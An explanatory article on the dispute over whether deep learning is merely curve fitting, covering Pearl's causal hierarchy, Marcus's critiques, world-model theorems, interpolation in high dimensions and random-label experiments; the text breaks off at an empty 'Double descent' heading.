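# Is deep learning only curve fitting? The dispute over understanding and what neural networks represent

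## What the charge of curve fitting says

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs from examples instead of writing rules by hand. To make a program that tells cats from dogs or continues a sentence, engineers take a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and tune the numbers until the function's outputs match a large set of known answers. Such programs now transcribe speech, label photographs, predict the shapes of proteins and produce fluent text.

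Researchers disagree about what the programs have learned, and since 2018 much of the dispute has gone under the name "curve fitting". Critics hold that a network only draws a very complicated curve through its data, with no grasp of what the data are about. Others hold that a curve that fits well enough must carry information about whatever produced the data, and some of them call that a form of understanding. The dispute was still going in August 2026, when the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* why AI does not "think" or "reason" as people do.

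### From a straight line to an image classifier

Suppose a student hangs weights from a spring. Loads of 100, 200 and 300 grams stretch it to 12.1, 13.9 and 16.0 centimetres. The three points lie almost on a straight line, so the student writes length = *a* × load + *b* and looks for the *a* and *b* that bring the line as close to the points as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the sum of the squared gaps,

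$$E(a,b)=\sum_i (a x_i + b - y_i)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is a load in hundreds of grams and $y_i$ the length the student measured. The sum is smallest at *a* = 1.95 and *b* = 10.1. These two numbers are the line's parameters, and finding them is curve fitting.

To fit the two parameters, a computer can start from arbitrary values, work out which small change to each would reduce the error fastest, make those changes and repeat. This procedure, called gradient descent, also tunes neural networks with millions or billions of parameters.

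A network has layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds adjustable constants and passes the results through a simple function σ, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next:

$$f_\theta(x)=\sigma_N(W_N\,\sigma_{N-1}(\cdots\sigma_1(W_1x+b_1)\cdots)+b_N).$$

θ stands for all the weights *W* and constants *b*. With the step that changes negative values to zero, the whole formula describes a surface of flat facets that meet at their edges. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a small network on 262,144 points from a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater. The surface it learned is visibly a patchwork of flat pieces.

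An image classifier works the same way in more dimensions. A computer stores a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels as a list of 784 numbers, and the network turns the list into a probability that the picture shows a cat. Its parameters start out random, so its first answers are no better than chance. Training compares each answer with the correct label, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After training, the network has divided the space of possible pictures into a cat region and a region for everything else, and the boundary between them is the "curve" in "curve fitting". Real classifiers are far bigger. The 2012 network that made deep learning famous had 60 million parameters and was trained on about a million pictures in roughly a thousand categories.

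Language models differ from other cases of curve fitting mainly in what they fit, which is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a text that begins "The cat is on the". Training adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, perhaps "mat".

Good answers on the training examples prove little, because a lookup table would give them too. Researchers therefore hold some examples back for testing. A same-source test uses examples from the same distribution as the training data, such as more photographs from the same websites. A shifted test uses examples that differ systematically, such as drawings of cats or photographs taken at night. The line fitted to the spring measurements can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. At 250 grams,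 inside the range of the measurements, the line gives 15.0 centimetres, which will match the real spring. At five kilograms it gives 107.6 centimetres, but the real spring will have lost its shape long before then, and nothing in the three measurements indicates this.

Much of the argument is about which properties of the pictures the classifier relies on. A feature is any property of an input that a network can compute and use in its answer, such as a horizontal edge or a furry texture. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and the system uses as a stand-in for it. If a unit in an early layer switches on for horizontal lines, and later layers use its output to find whiskers, the unit's activity represents horizontal lines.

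Many different surfaces fit the same training pictures equally well. The one a learner finds depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some of these surfaces over others. Most image networks of the 2010s used convolution, a wiring scheme that applies the same detectors at every position. A network with this bias treats a circle at the bottom right like a circle at the top left, even if every circle in its training pictures was at the top left.

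### Pearl, Marcus and the slogan

The slogan comes from Judea Pearl, who won the 2011 Turing Award largely for a method that lets machines reason with probabilities. Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) quotes him as saying, "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting." People who repeat the line usually leave out that Pearl also called the exercise "complex and nontrivial" and said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems.

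Pearl's complaint was that fitting a curve is enough to answer only some kinds of questions. A program can learn from hospital records that malaria and fever go together. But Pearl argued that a machine needs a model of its environment to answer the higher questions in his causal hierarchy, such as whether malaria causes the fever or what would happen if doctors changed the treatment.

Pearl has since changed part of this view. When Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked whether AI was still at the level of fitting functions to data, Pearl answered that things had changed, since text can contain causal knowledge that its writers have already worked out. He had given ChatGPT a puzzle about a firing squad and, after some prompting, got what he called an A+ answer. He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. In January 2026 he told the podcaster Sam Harris,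 according to the transcript in StationLM's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), that language models summarise world models written by people and do not discover them from data, and that more data and computing power will not change this. His case now rests on where the causal knowledge comes from, rather than on curve fitting alone.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had published a different complaint a few months before the Pearl interview. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) lists ten concerns, most of which arise because networks do well on examples close to their training data but fail on ones further from it. Marcus had seen this pattern in the 1990s, in small networks that learned to copy even numbers but failed on odd ones.

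One of Marcus's newer cases was Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball. According to a widely shared video, a DeepMind system realised after 240 minutes of training that tunnelling through the wall was the best technique. Marcus replied that the system had no concept of a tunnel or a wall. He cited researchers at the company Vicarious, who found that a more efficient successor to the system failed when they changed the game slightly, for instance by moving the paddle to another height or putting a wall in the middle of the screen. A second case was reading comprehension. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one distracting sentence to each passage in a question-answering test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

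These systems date from around 2015 to 2017, and their scores can't be used to judge the models of 2026. Researchers still use the method, which is to change something that should not matter and check whether the system still answers correctly.

Marcus made the point more precisely in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, December 2018). An image network had labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. Snow is often present when snowploughs are, Marcus observed, but it isn't part of what makes something a snowplough, and a network that fits correlations has trouble distinguishing what often appears with an object from the properties of the object itself. He still wanted to keep deep learning, which he called a terrific tool for some kinds of problem, but he rejected the idea that it might reach general intelligence on its own with a little more time and data.

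### The case that prediction requires a model

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the opposite view in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind that token. He granted that this is statistics, but argued that to compress the statistics of human writing, a model has to capture what in the world creates them, including people's thoughts and feelings.

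The argument is easier to assess with a toy case from *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), in which a source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through sees the digits but must infer the position in the cycle.

- If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the position is certain, because a random 0 would have had another 0 after it. The next digit is random, and the one after that is 0.
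- If they are 1 and 0, the last digit was either the random one or the start of a new cycle, with equal odds. The next digit is 0 in the one case and 1 in the other.

Both times, the right forecast for the next digit is fifty-fifty. But an observer who stored only that forecast would lose information that later forecasts depend on. The observer needs to keep the set of odds over the hidden positions, which researchers call a belief state.

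Large language models carry such states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) fed six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 artificial sources with hidden states. They then trained probes, small models that read a property off a network's internal states, to recover the correct odds. At the best layer, the probes scored between 0.83 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a perfect reading. When the researchers replaced the odds inside the model with odds from an unrelated point, its predictions became substantially worse, which is good evidence that the model was using them. Accurate predictions alone would not have shown this, because in the model they examined most closely, a rule that looks back only three to five symbols typically forecasts about as well.

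Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee a belief state. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that for some sources there is a next-token predictor whose final internal state, the one from which it computes its output, is not a belief state. The digit source suggests how this can happen. A network that processes the whole sequence afresh at every step can end in the same final state after 01 as after 10, since the forecast is fifty-fifty both times, and still get every forecast right. Sutskever's "means" is therefore too strong. Prediction can push a network towards representing what produces its data, but we have to check whether a given network does so.

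The model of the environment that Pearl asked for is now usually called a world model. It is an internal representation of the objects in a domain, their states and the rules by which those states change. For chess, it would represent where the pieces stand and how each may move. The term is used loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models. The same paper points out that a world model needs to represent only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose, not every detail.

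There is a theorem on this side too, about systems that act. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take a world model to be an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. They consider an agent that can pursue goals made up of as many as *n* sub-goals in a row, and whose failure rate, compared with the best possible agent, is at most δ. Anyone who can query such an agent's choices can work out each probability to within

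$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a flawless agent (δ = 0) and 51 sub-goals, an observer can estimate the probability of a fifty-fifty transition to within 0.1. An observer can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. The original proof assumes that the agent observes its environment fully and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. The result concerns what an outsider can extract from behaviour, and does not show that the agent contains a separate component that it uses as a stand-in for the world.

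### Three claims under one slogan

The word "just" in Pearl's remark makes it easy to confuse three claims. The training claim is that training a network amounts to fitting a curve to data. The cue claim is that the fitted curve captures superficial cues but not the underlying structure. The understanding claim is that such a system cannot understand.

The training claim is true. Even Freeborn, who argues that deep learning systems often achieve a kind of understanding, writes that "neural networks really are sophisticated curve fitters" if one takes them literally.

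This implies much less than the slogan suggests, as Freeborn shows with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded where Mars had been and could estimate positions between the entries in his tables. Johannes Kepler found that an ellipse with the Sun at one focus yields the same positions, and Isaac Newton later derived the ellipse from a law of force. Kepler's ellipse is a curve with a few adjustable numbers that he fitted to data, so the training claim is as true of it as of any network. But the cue claim is false of it, because planets do move in near-ellipses around the Sun. The student's spring is a simpler example. The fitted 10.1 centimetres estimates the spring's length with nothing hanging from it, which the student never measured.

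The claim that a network relies on cues needs evidence about that particular network on a particular task. One system's failure at altered Breakout games supports the claim for that system. Freeborn describes shortcuts, such as classifying an object by its background, as the wrong kind of compression, because the network has found a regularity in the training set rather than in the thing it is meant to recognise.

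The claim that neural networks cannot understand needs a further premise about what understanding requires. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" offer such premises, but the slogan alone contains none. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls the step from "only statistics" to "cannot understand" the Redescription Fallacy. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is only neurons firing. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski (2024) argues similarly that engineers do train language models to predict tokens, but that this description leaves out much of what the finished models do. These replies rebut one argument against understanding, but they are not evidence that the models understand.

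Whether the understanding claim holds depends a good deal on how understanding is defined. Freeborn proposes a deliberately undemanding definition, on which a system understands some property of a thing if it contains a model that tracks real regularities, connects reliably to the thing and yields predictions without memorising. Kepler easily qualifies, and so do some networks, which makes the understanding claim false by this definition. A critic who thinks understanding requires more than tracking can accept all of this and still deny that the networks understand. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, tracks the planets rather well, but nobody thinks it understands gravity. Understanding also comes in degrees on Freeborn's definition, so one network can track real structure in part of its domain and rely on superficial cues in the rest. Freeborn thinks this is the usual case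 and calls it "fractured understanding".

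## Mathematical arguments from the form of a neural network

Some arguments against neural networks start from the kind of function they compute. If a network can only compute a function made of flat pieces, or only map inputs to outputs, then perhaps no amount of training could make it understand causes or laws. The premise is largely correct, and it is a theorem for one common type of network.

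### A patchwork of flat pieces

Engineers call the step that replaces negative numbers with zero a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\sigma(z)=\max(0,z).$$

Its graph is two straight lines that meet in a kink at zero. Adding such units together, or feeding one into another, produces more kinks but never a curved stretch. A network built from ReLUs therefore cuts the space of inputs into regions $P_k$ with flat sides, and within each region it computes

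$$f(x)=A_k x+b_k \quad\text{for } x\in P_k.$$

$A_k$ and $b_k$ depend on which units are switched on in that region. Neighbouring pieces have the same values where they meet, so the surface has creases but no gaps. Freeborn trained a network with 697 parameters on a landscape, and everything it learned about the landscape is in how these pieces fit together.

Flat pieces can be combined to approximate curves. The sum max(0, *x*) − 2 max(0, *x* − 1) + max(0, *x* − 2) is a tent that rises from 0 to a peak at *x* = 1 and falls back to 0 at *x* = 2. Added together, overlapping tents of different heights can follow any continuous curve over a finite stretch as closely as one likes. Mathematicians have proved the same for many dimensions, which is why they call neural networks universal function approximators.

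A ReLU network can closely approximate a law of physics with straight pieces. Without air resistance, a stone falls 4.9*t*² metres in *t* seconds, and about 350 straight pieces match this to within a millimetre for the first ten seconds. So the straight pieces can't show that a network has missed the law, but they do limit the network's predictions outside the data. A ReLU network has finitely many kinks, and beyond the last one it continues in a straight line. If the last kink comes just before ten seconds, the network predicts that the stone will have fallen about 1,470 metres after twenty seconds, when the true distance is 1,960.

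The formula is exact only for ReLU networks. Most language models use smoother units and multiply internal values by one another, so their surfaces are not literally flat. They are still functions fitted to data, and some critics object to that more general fact.

In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA, objected that a function leaves out the mechanism. He didn't consider being a function a defect in itself, since every behaviour, intelligent or not, is a function from inputs to outputs. He also thought the term "curve fitting" understated the rich structure of the functions in deep networks. Suppose a machine blows air into a balloon, which lifts a lever. From enough measurements, we can fit the lever's height as a function of the amount of air. But the fitted function can't explain why the lever doesn't rise in proportion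 to the air, or predict what will happen if someone pinches the balloon.

Darwiche borrowed a second example from Pearl, who compares a map with a list of left and right turns. The list is useless once a road is closed, and nobody could write a list for every combination of closures, since just thirty roads allow over a billion.

Both examples depend on which function we choose. If we measure how hard someone pinches the balloon and add that as an input, a fitted function can predict the lever's height for a pinched balloon too. A route planner is also a function, from a destination and a set of closed roads to a list of turns, and a short program can compute it without storing a billion lists. Darwiche's examples do show that the inputs have to be able to express the question and that the function has to compute its answers compactly. A neural network may or may not meet these requirements.

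### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorted questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what we can learn about one thing from seeing another. Questions of intervention are about what will happen if we do something. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if we had acted differently, given what did happen. In *The Domestication of Causal Reasoning*, Pearl (2020) proposed the term "deep understanding" for what any system has if it can handle all three levels.

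Suppose two lamps, X and Y, stand in a house across the street, and a neighbour notes every evening which of them are on. Each is on half the time, and they agree on 80% of evenings. So both are on 40% of evenings, both are off on 40%, X alone is on 10%, and Y alone is on 10%. The neighbour can calculate the association between the lamps from these figures, since the chance that Y is on when X is on is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

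Now someone enters the house and switches X on by hand. Pearl writes do(*X* = 1) for such an action, to distinguish it from merely seeing that X is on. If a slightly faulty cable makes Y follow X, then

$$P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))=0.8.$$

If the cable runs the other way and makes X follow Y, the hand on the switch overrides the cable and Y carries on as before:

$$P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))=0.5.$$

The neighbour's notes would be the same in both houses, however many evenings the neighbour watched. A network that starts from the same random parameters and trains on the same notes will end up with the same final parameters, so it will give the same answer in both houses and be wrong in at least one.

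Counterfactual questions are even harder, because experiments may not settle them. Suppose we know that the cable runs from X to Y and has one of two faults. With the first fault, Y matches X on 80% of evenings and is in the opposite state on the rest. With the second, Y matches X on 60% of evenings, and on the rest it is on or off with equal probability, regardless of X. Under either fault, Y is on with probability 0.8 when we switch X on and 0.2 when we switch X off, so switching X and observing Y cannot tell us which fault the cable has.

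Last night both lamps were on. Would Y have been on if X had been off?

- With the first cable, it certainly would not. The cable must have been copying, so it would have copied the off state too.
- With the second, the chance is one in four. Y was on because of copying with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and because of the random setting with probability 0.25, in which case it would have been on anyway.

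The lamps illustrate the causal hierarchy theorem of Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, which states that answers to all questions of association are almost never enough to answer all questions of intervention. Pearl's hierarchy limits what any method can learn from a given kind of data. A statistician, a lookup table or a child at the window would be in the same position as a neural network, unless they could assume something more about how the lamps work. The hierarchy counts against a neural network only if the network has no other source of causal information.

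### Causal knowledge in the training data

Many networks do have other sources. Suppose a visitor sets lamp X at random on some evenings, and the neighbour marks those evenings in a new column of the notes. We can now fit the state of Y to two inputs, the state of X and the new column. For evenings when the visitor switched X on, the fitted value will be close to 0.8 in one house and 0.5 in the other. We have used ordinary curve fitting to answer a question about intervention correctly. Programs that learn by playing games or moving robots collect this kind of data whenever they act.

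Language models have another source of causal information, because people describe experimental results and how things work in writing. A sentence describing the faulty cable can settle even the counterfactual question, which no record of the lamps could. Pearl acknowledged this source in 2023.

Even before that, Pearl's criticism was milder than "impossible". In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) imagines starting with a simple network, like an amoeba, and letting it interact with its environment and mutate until it reaches the intellect of Einstein. He allows that evolution may have worked roughly this way, but he thinks it is a bad plan for engineers because it is slow and wastes the science we already have. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, data were scarce and unreliable, and people had to act quickly on prior models of how epidemics spread. Pearl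 recommended combining data with human-made models.

Pearl also discussed by email with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, whether causal reasoning is a special inductive bias within machine learning or whether machine learning should supplement causal inference. Pearl took the second view, and compared causal discovery without prior causal concepts to looking for a needle in a haystack without ever having seen a needle. Their dispute is about research strategy, and the fact that a network is a fitted function doesn't settle it.

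### What a capable agent must have learned

A different line of argument infers what a system has learned from how well it performs. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a system that copes well enough with changes must have learned a causal model of whatever produces its data.

The lamps illustrate the idea of the proof. An agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether Y is on, without looking. We tell it that a visitor will force Y off with probability *q*, and will otherwise force X on. If the cable runs from X to Y, the chance that Y is on is 0.8(1 − *q*). A perfect agent guesses "on" until *q* reaches 0.375, where this chance falls to one half, and "off" above that. If the cable runs from Y to X, the chance is only 0.5(1 − *q*), so the agent guesses "off" as soon as *q* is above zero. We can therefore work out the cable's direction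 from the agent's guesses alone, as well as its reliability, since 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. Richens and Everitt's general procedure searches for such switching points in environments with any finite number of variables.

One can recover an approximate model from an imperfect agent. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible score. When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. This error may make weak causal links impossible to detect.

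The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The agent has to do well, without retraining, after every "local" intervention on the relevant variables and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes one variable without regard to the others, such as by fixing it at a value or shifting it by a constant. The agent's decision also must not influence the environment, a condition that a classifier or forecaster can meet but a driver cannot. Richens and Everitt expected that a later proof could drop this condition. The theorem fails in some finely balanced environments, but a randomly chosen environment has probability zero of being one of them.

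The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed, but it also covers agents that cope without this information, since they could be given it and ignore it. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to relearn medicine. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know fairly accurately how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

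Both sides can use this result. A network that is robust in the required sense has learned causes, even if its engineers only fitted it to data. But if its training data don't determine the causes, as with the neighbour's notes, it can't be robust in that sense, whatever its size. We can't tell from the theorem which case a particular network falls under.

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns agents that pursue new goals in an environment with fixed transition probabilities. It assumes finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two available actions. To extract the agent's model of the environment, an observer gives it either-or goals. Suppose that pushing a door opens it with an unknown probability *P*. The observer could ask the agent to make the door open either at most *k* times in 50 pushes or more than *k* times, and see which goal it pursues.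 A competent agent changes its choice when *k* is near 50*P*, so the observer can estimate *P* by varying *k*.

This agent can be ignorant of rare transitions if it is imperfect or its goals are short. It also doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, because both directions can produce the same transition probabilities. In the example of the two lamps, an agent could excel at every task in the house without knowing which way the cable runs. Adapting to a changed environment therefore takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

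An agent with only one goal may need much less than a full world model. For an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) puts the information that an optimal policy for a single reward carries about its surroundings at *n* log *m* bits. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full world model would need a probability distribution for each of the 100 combinations of a state and an action. Being very good at one goal is therefore weak evidence of a world model, and the 2025 theorem is stronger because it requires many different goals.

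### Inside and outside the training data

Critics often describe the limits of curve fitting in terms of interpolation and extrapolation. A fitted curve is reliable between the data points but not beyond them, as with the spring and the falling stone. The standard example for neural networks is Marcus's test with even and odd numbers, in which a three-layer network had to learn the simple function *f*(*x*) = *x* from even numbers written in binary.

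The network failed on odd numbers because of how it learned. Gradient descent changes a weight in the first layer in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the weights attached to the last input digit never changed, and the network learned to keep the last output digit at 0. The rules "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, which is always 0" fit the training data equally well. People find the first rule more natural, but this network's inductive bias favoured the second.

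The form of the network didn't cause the failure, since max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*) equals *x* for every number. The way Marcus presented the numbers mattered a great deal. If the input had been a single quantity instead of a row of digits, 7 would have been halfway between 6 and 8, and a fitted straight line would have given the right answer.

Whether a point lies "between" others therefore depends on the coordinates. Mathematicians extend the idea to any number of coordinates with the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of a set of points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Every weighted average of even binary numbers has 0 as its last digit, so odd numbers are outside the hull. By this definition, Marcus's network failed at extrapolation.

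But on this definition nearly everything is extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions a new input almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. They start from a theorem about points spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball. For large *d*, a new point is almost certain to lie outside the hull of *N* earlier points unless *N* exceeds roughly

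$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion points, and for a small grey picture with 784 pixels it is more than $10^{115}$. The numbers are so large because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, over 99% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius, so a new point usually lies beyond the others in some direction. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

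Photographs aren't spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues checked real data. In one test, they used a random selection of the 512 numbers with which a trained image network describes each picture. With 10 of the numbers, 90% of the test pictures from ImageNet, a large photo collection, were inside the hull of about a million training pictures. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 only 1%. The network still classifies pictures outside the hull well, so being outside it does not predict failure. That is a good reason to stop citing "networks only interpolate" as an established fact, at least in the geometric sense.

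François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, defends a different version of the claim. In *Fundamentals of machine learning*, he writes that natural data lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, most arrays of 784 pixels look like noise, but those that look like handwritten digits form a connected surface, along which one digit can gradually change into another while still looking like a digit at every step. A network learns to flatten this surface, like a person smoothing a crumpled sheet of paper, and then interpolates along it.

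A circle shows how Chollet and Balestriero can both be right. A new point on a circle is always outside the convex hull of the other points on it, however many there are, because the hull has straight edges and the circle bulges beyond them. Yet if we describe each point by its angle, the new point lies between two neighbours. Balestriero and colleagues made the same observation with a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions. Whether points fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, not the dimension of the curve itself. They took this as a reply to people who hope to defend interpolation by arguing that data lie on a manifold. The reply works if interpolation means averaging the inputs, but Chollet explicitly means something else, since the average of two pictures of digits usually isn't a digit.

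Chollet concludes that we should expect nothing from a deep learning model beyond "crude interpolation between its training samples". Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning*, the publisher's summary of the book's third edition, still restricts such models to inputs very close to the ones in training. This doesn't follow from the geometry. "Close" now means close on a surface that the network has learned, and almost any success can count as interpolation on some surface. Making the claim testable would require specifying the surface before seeing which inputs the network gets right. Freeborn thinks that most predictions do lie outside the hull and near the manifold, and that networks probably do badly once they leave the manifold. That is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about trained networks and doesn't follow from their being curves.

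### When a network recovers hidden variables

Marcus's network found a rule that fits the data but isn't the one people have in mind. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, give conditions under which training guarantees the intended rule. They assume that a few hidden variables produce the data, and count a network as having learned the world model if its internal representation recovers those variables, apart from their order and sign.

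In general this is impossible from the data alone, because other sets of variables would explain the same observations equally well. For example, suppose the data are photographs of a room where a lamp may be on or off and a door open or closed. A network could represent the lamp and the door, or it could represent the lamp and whether the two match (on and open, or off and closed). Each description can be worked out from the other, so the photographs give no reason to favour either.

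Zhang and colleagues use an inductive bias towards simple functions to choose between representations that are otherwise tied. They write each yes-or-no variable as +1 or −1, which makes every function of these variables a sum of products. A function's degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. For a network that represents the lamp and the door, the match has degree 2 because it equals lamp × door. For a network that represents the lamp and the match, the door is harder, with degree 2, because it equals lamp × match.

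| Question about the photograph | Degree with lamp and door | Degree with lamp and match |
|---|---|---|
| Is the lamp on? | 1 | 1 |
| Is the door open? | 1 | 2 |
| Are they in the same state? | 2 | 1 |

If all three questions are equally common, each description has a total complexity of 4. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that when training tasks are drawn uniformly at random from all possible functions, every adequate representation has the same complexity on average. But if people ask about the door more often than about the match, the description in terms of lamp and door is simpler overall. The main theorem is that, as the number of tasks grows without limit, even a slight preference for tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables is enough to favor a representation in those variables.

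For a single task, a direct solution is never more complex than one that first recovers the hidden variables, so a bias toward simplicity doesn't favour recovering them. A network that learns many tasks can reuse one representation of those variables, and with enough tasks this becomes simpler than solving each one directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction counts as many tasks at once, which would help explain why language models often contain recognisable variables.

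The theorem has other conditions:

- The input must fully determine the hidden variables, and every combination of them must be possible in training.
- Some of the tasks must have degree 1, though these can be extremely rare.
- Training must actually find the solution with the lowest total degree.
- The network's units must be able to express low-degree functions cheaply.

The flat pieces explain why the last condition matters. A ReLU network can approximate *x*² as closely as we like within the training range, but the simplest function it can use to fit the data there isn't *x*², so its predictions are wrong outside that range. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the ReLUs in each layer with units that either pass their input on unchanged or square it. The altered networks were much better at continuing quadratic and cubic curves beyond the training range.

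They then made the same change in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and trained it to predict the motion of thrown and colliding objects. The standard and altered transformers both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the altered one made smaller errors on objects with new speeds and sizes. The experiments were small, but they show that a network's form affects which of the many well-fitting functions training is likely to find.

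### What the proofs leave to experiment

We can only find out whether a real network meets the conditions of these theorems by testing it. Zhang and colleagues assume that training finds the simplest solution, but experiments with random labels show that networks can also memorize examples that have no pattern. Testing on data from the same source as the training data isn't always enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that for some tasks, a network that recovers the hidden variables and one that doesn't can both score perfectly on such a test, while on shifted data the first makes no errors and the second fails badly.

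An agent can also learn a good model without meeting the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals no matter how much training they received, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. A simplified version of the extraction procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

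Researchers have to intervene on an agent's internal states to find out whether it consults such a model when it chooses. Richens and colleagues point out that even this test is not fully independent of the theory. Anyone who expects an agent to adapt sensibly when its internal picture of the world is altered already assumes much of what a causal model would explain.

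## Training experiments on memorising and generalising

Statisticians long distrusted any model with more parameters than data points. John von Neumann reportedly said that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five. The student from the first section could have fitted all three spring measurements exactly with the parabola length = 0.15*x*² + 1.35*x* + 10.6. But its slight bend probably comes from small errors in reading the ruler, and at 500 grams the parabola predicts 21.1 centimetres where the line predicts 19.9. Statisticians call this overfitting. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's warning that a model that makes no errors on its training examples has overfitted them and will usually do badly on new data.

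If the warning applied to neural networks, a network that fits all its examples would be little better than a lookup table.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this expectation directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Their networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, at least 24 for every training photograph. After training the networks on the true labels, they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. One frog might now be labelled a truck and the next a ship, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them.

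| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (a small version of Google's Inception) | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Convolutional | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. On ImageNet's roughly one million pictures, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones.

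The convolutional network did more than memorise the true labels, because it classified 86% of new photographs correctly, and a pure lookup table has no entry for a new photograph. The network's size, wiring and training method can't explain this success on their own, because all three were the same when the network learned nothing useful. The explanation also has to include the pattern in the true labels.

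Such networks are also not limited to learning a small set of simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a network with that limit would have made many errors on the random training labels.

Zhang and colleagues also examined regularisation, the usual remedy for overfitting. One form, weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero during training. Regularisation raised test scores somewhat, but the networks generalised without it. The ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels even with two forms of regularisation switched on.

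Memorising provably needs no special architecture. A two-layer ReLU network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* examples with *d* input numbers each. The proof builds such a network by placing the examples along a line, putting one kink in the function before each example, and setting the slopes one after another so that the function reaches every required value. For CIFAR-10, with pictures cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, about 102,000 weights are enough.

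A network that succeeds on new pictures may still be using stored examples. Zhang and colleagues also tested a formula that compares a new picture with every training picture and adds up their contributions, giving more weight to similar ones. When it compared raw pixels, it classified 54% of the test pictures correctly, slightly more than the fully connected network. When it compared the outputs of randomly chosen convolutional filters, it classified 83% correctly. This method stores every training picture and generalises because its measure of similarity suits photographs. We can't determine from a test score alone whether a network works like this or has found a more compact rule.

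### Double descent

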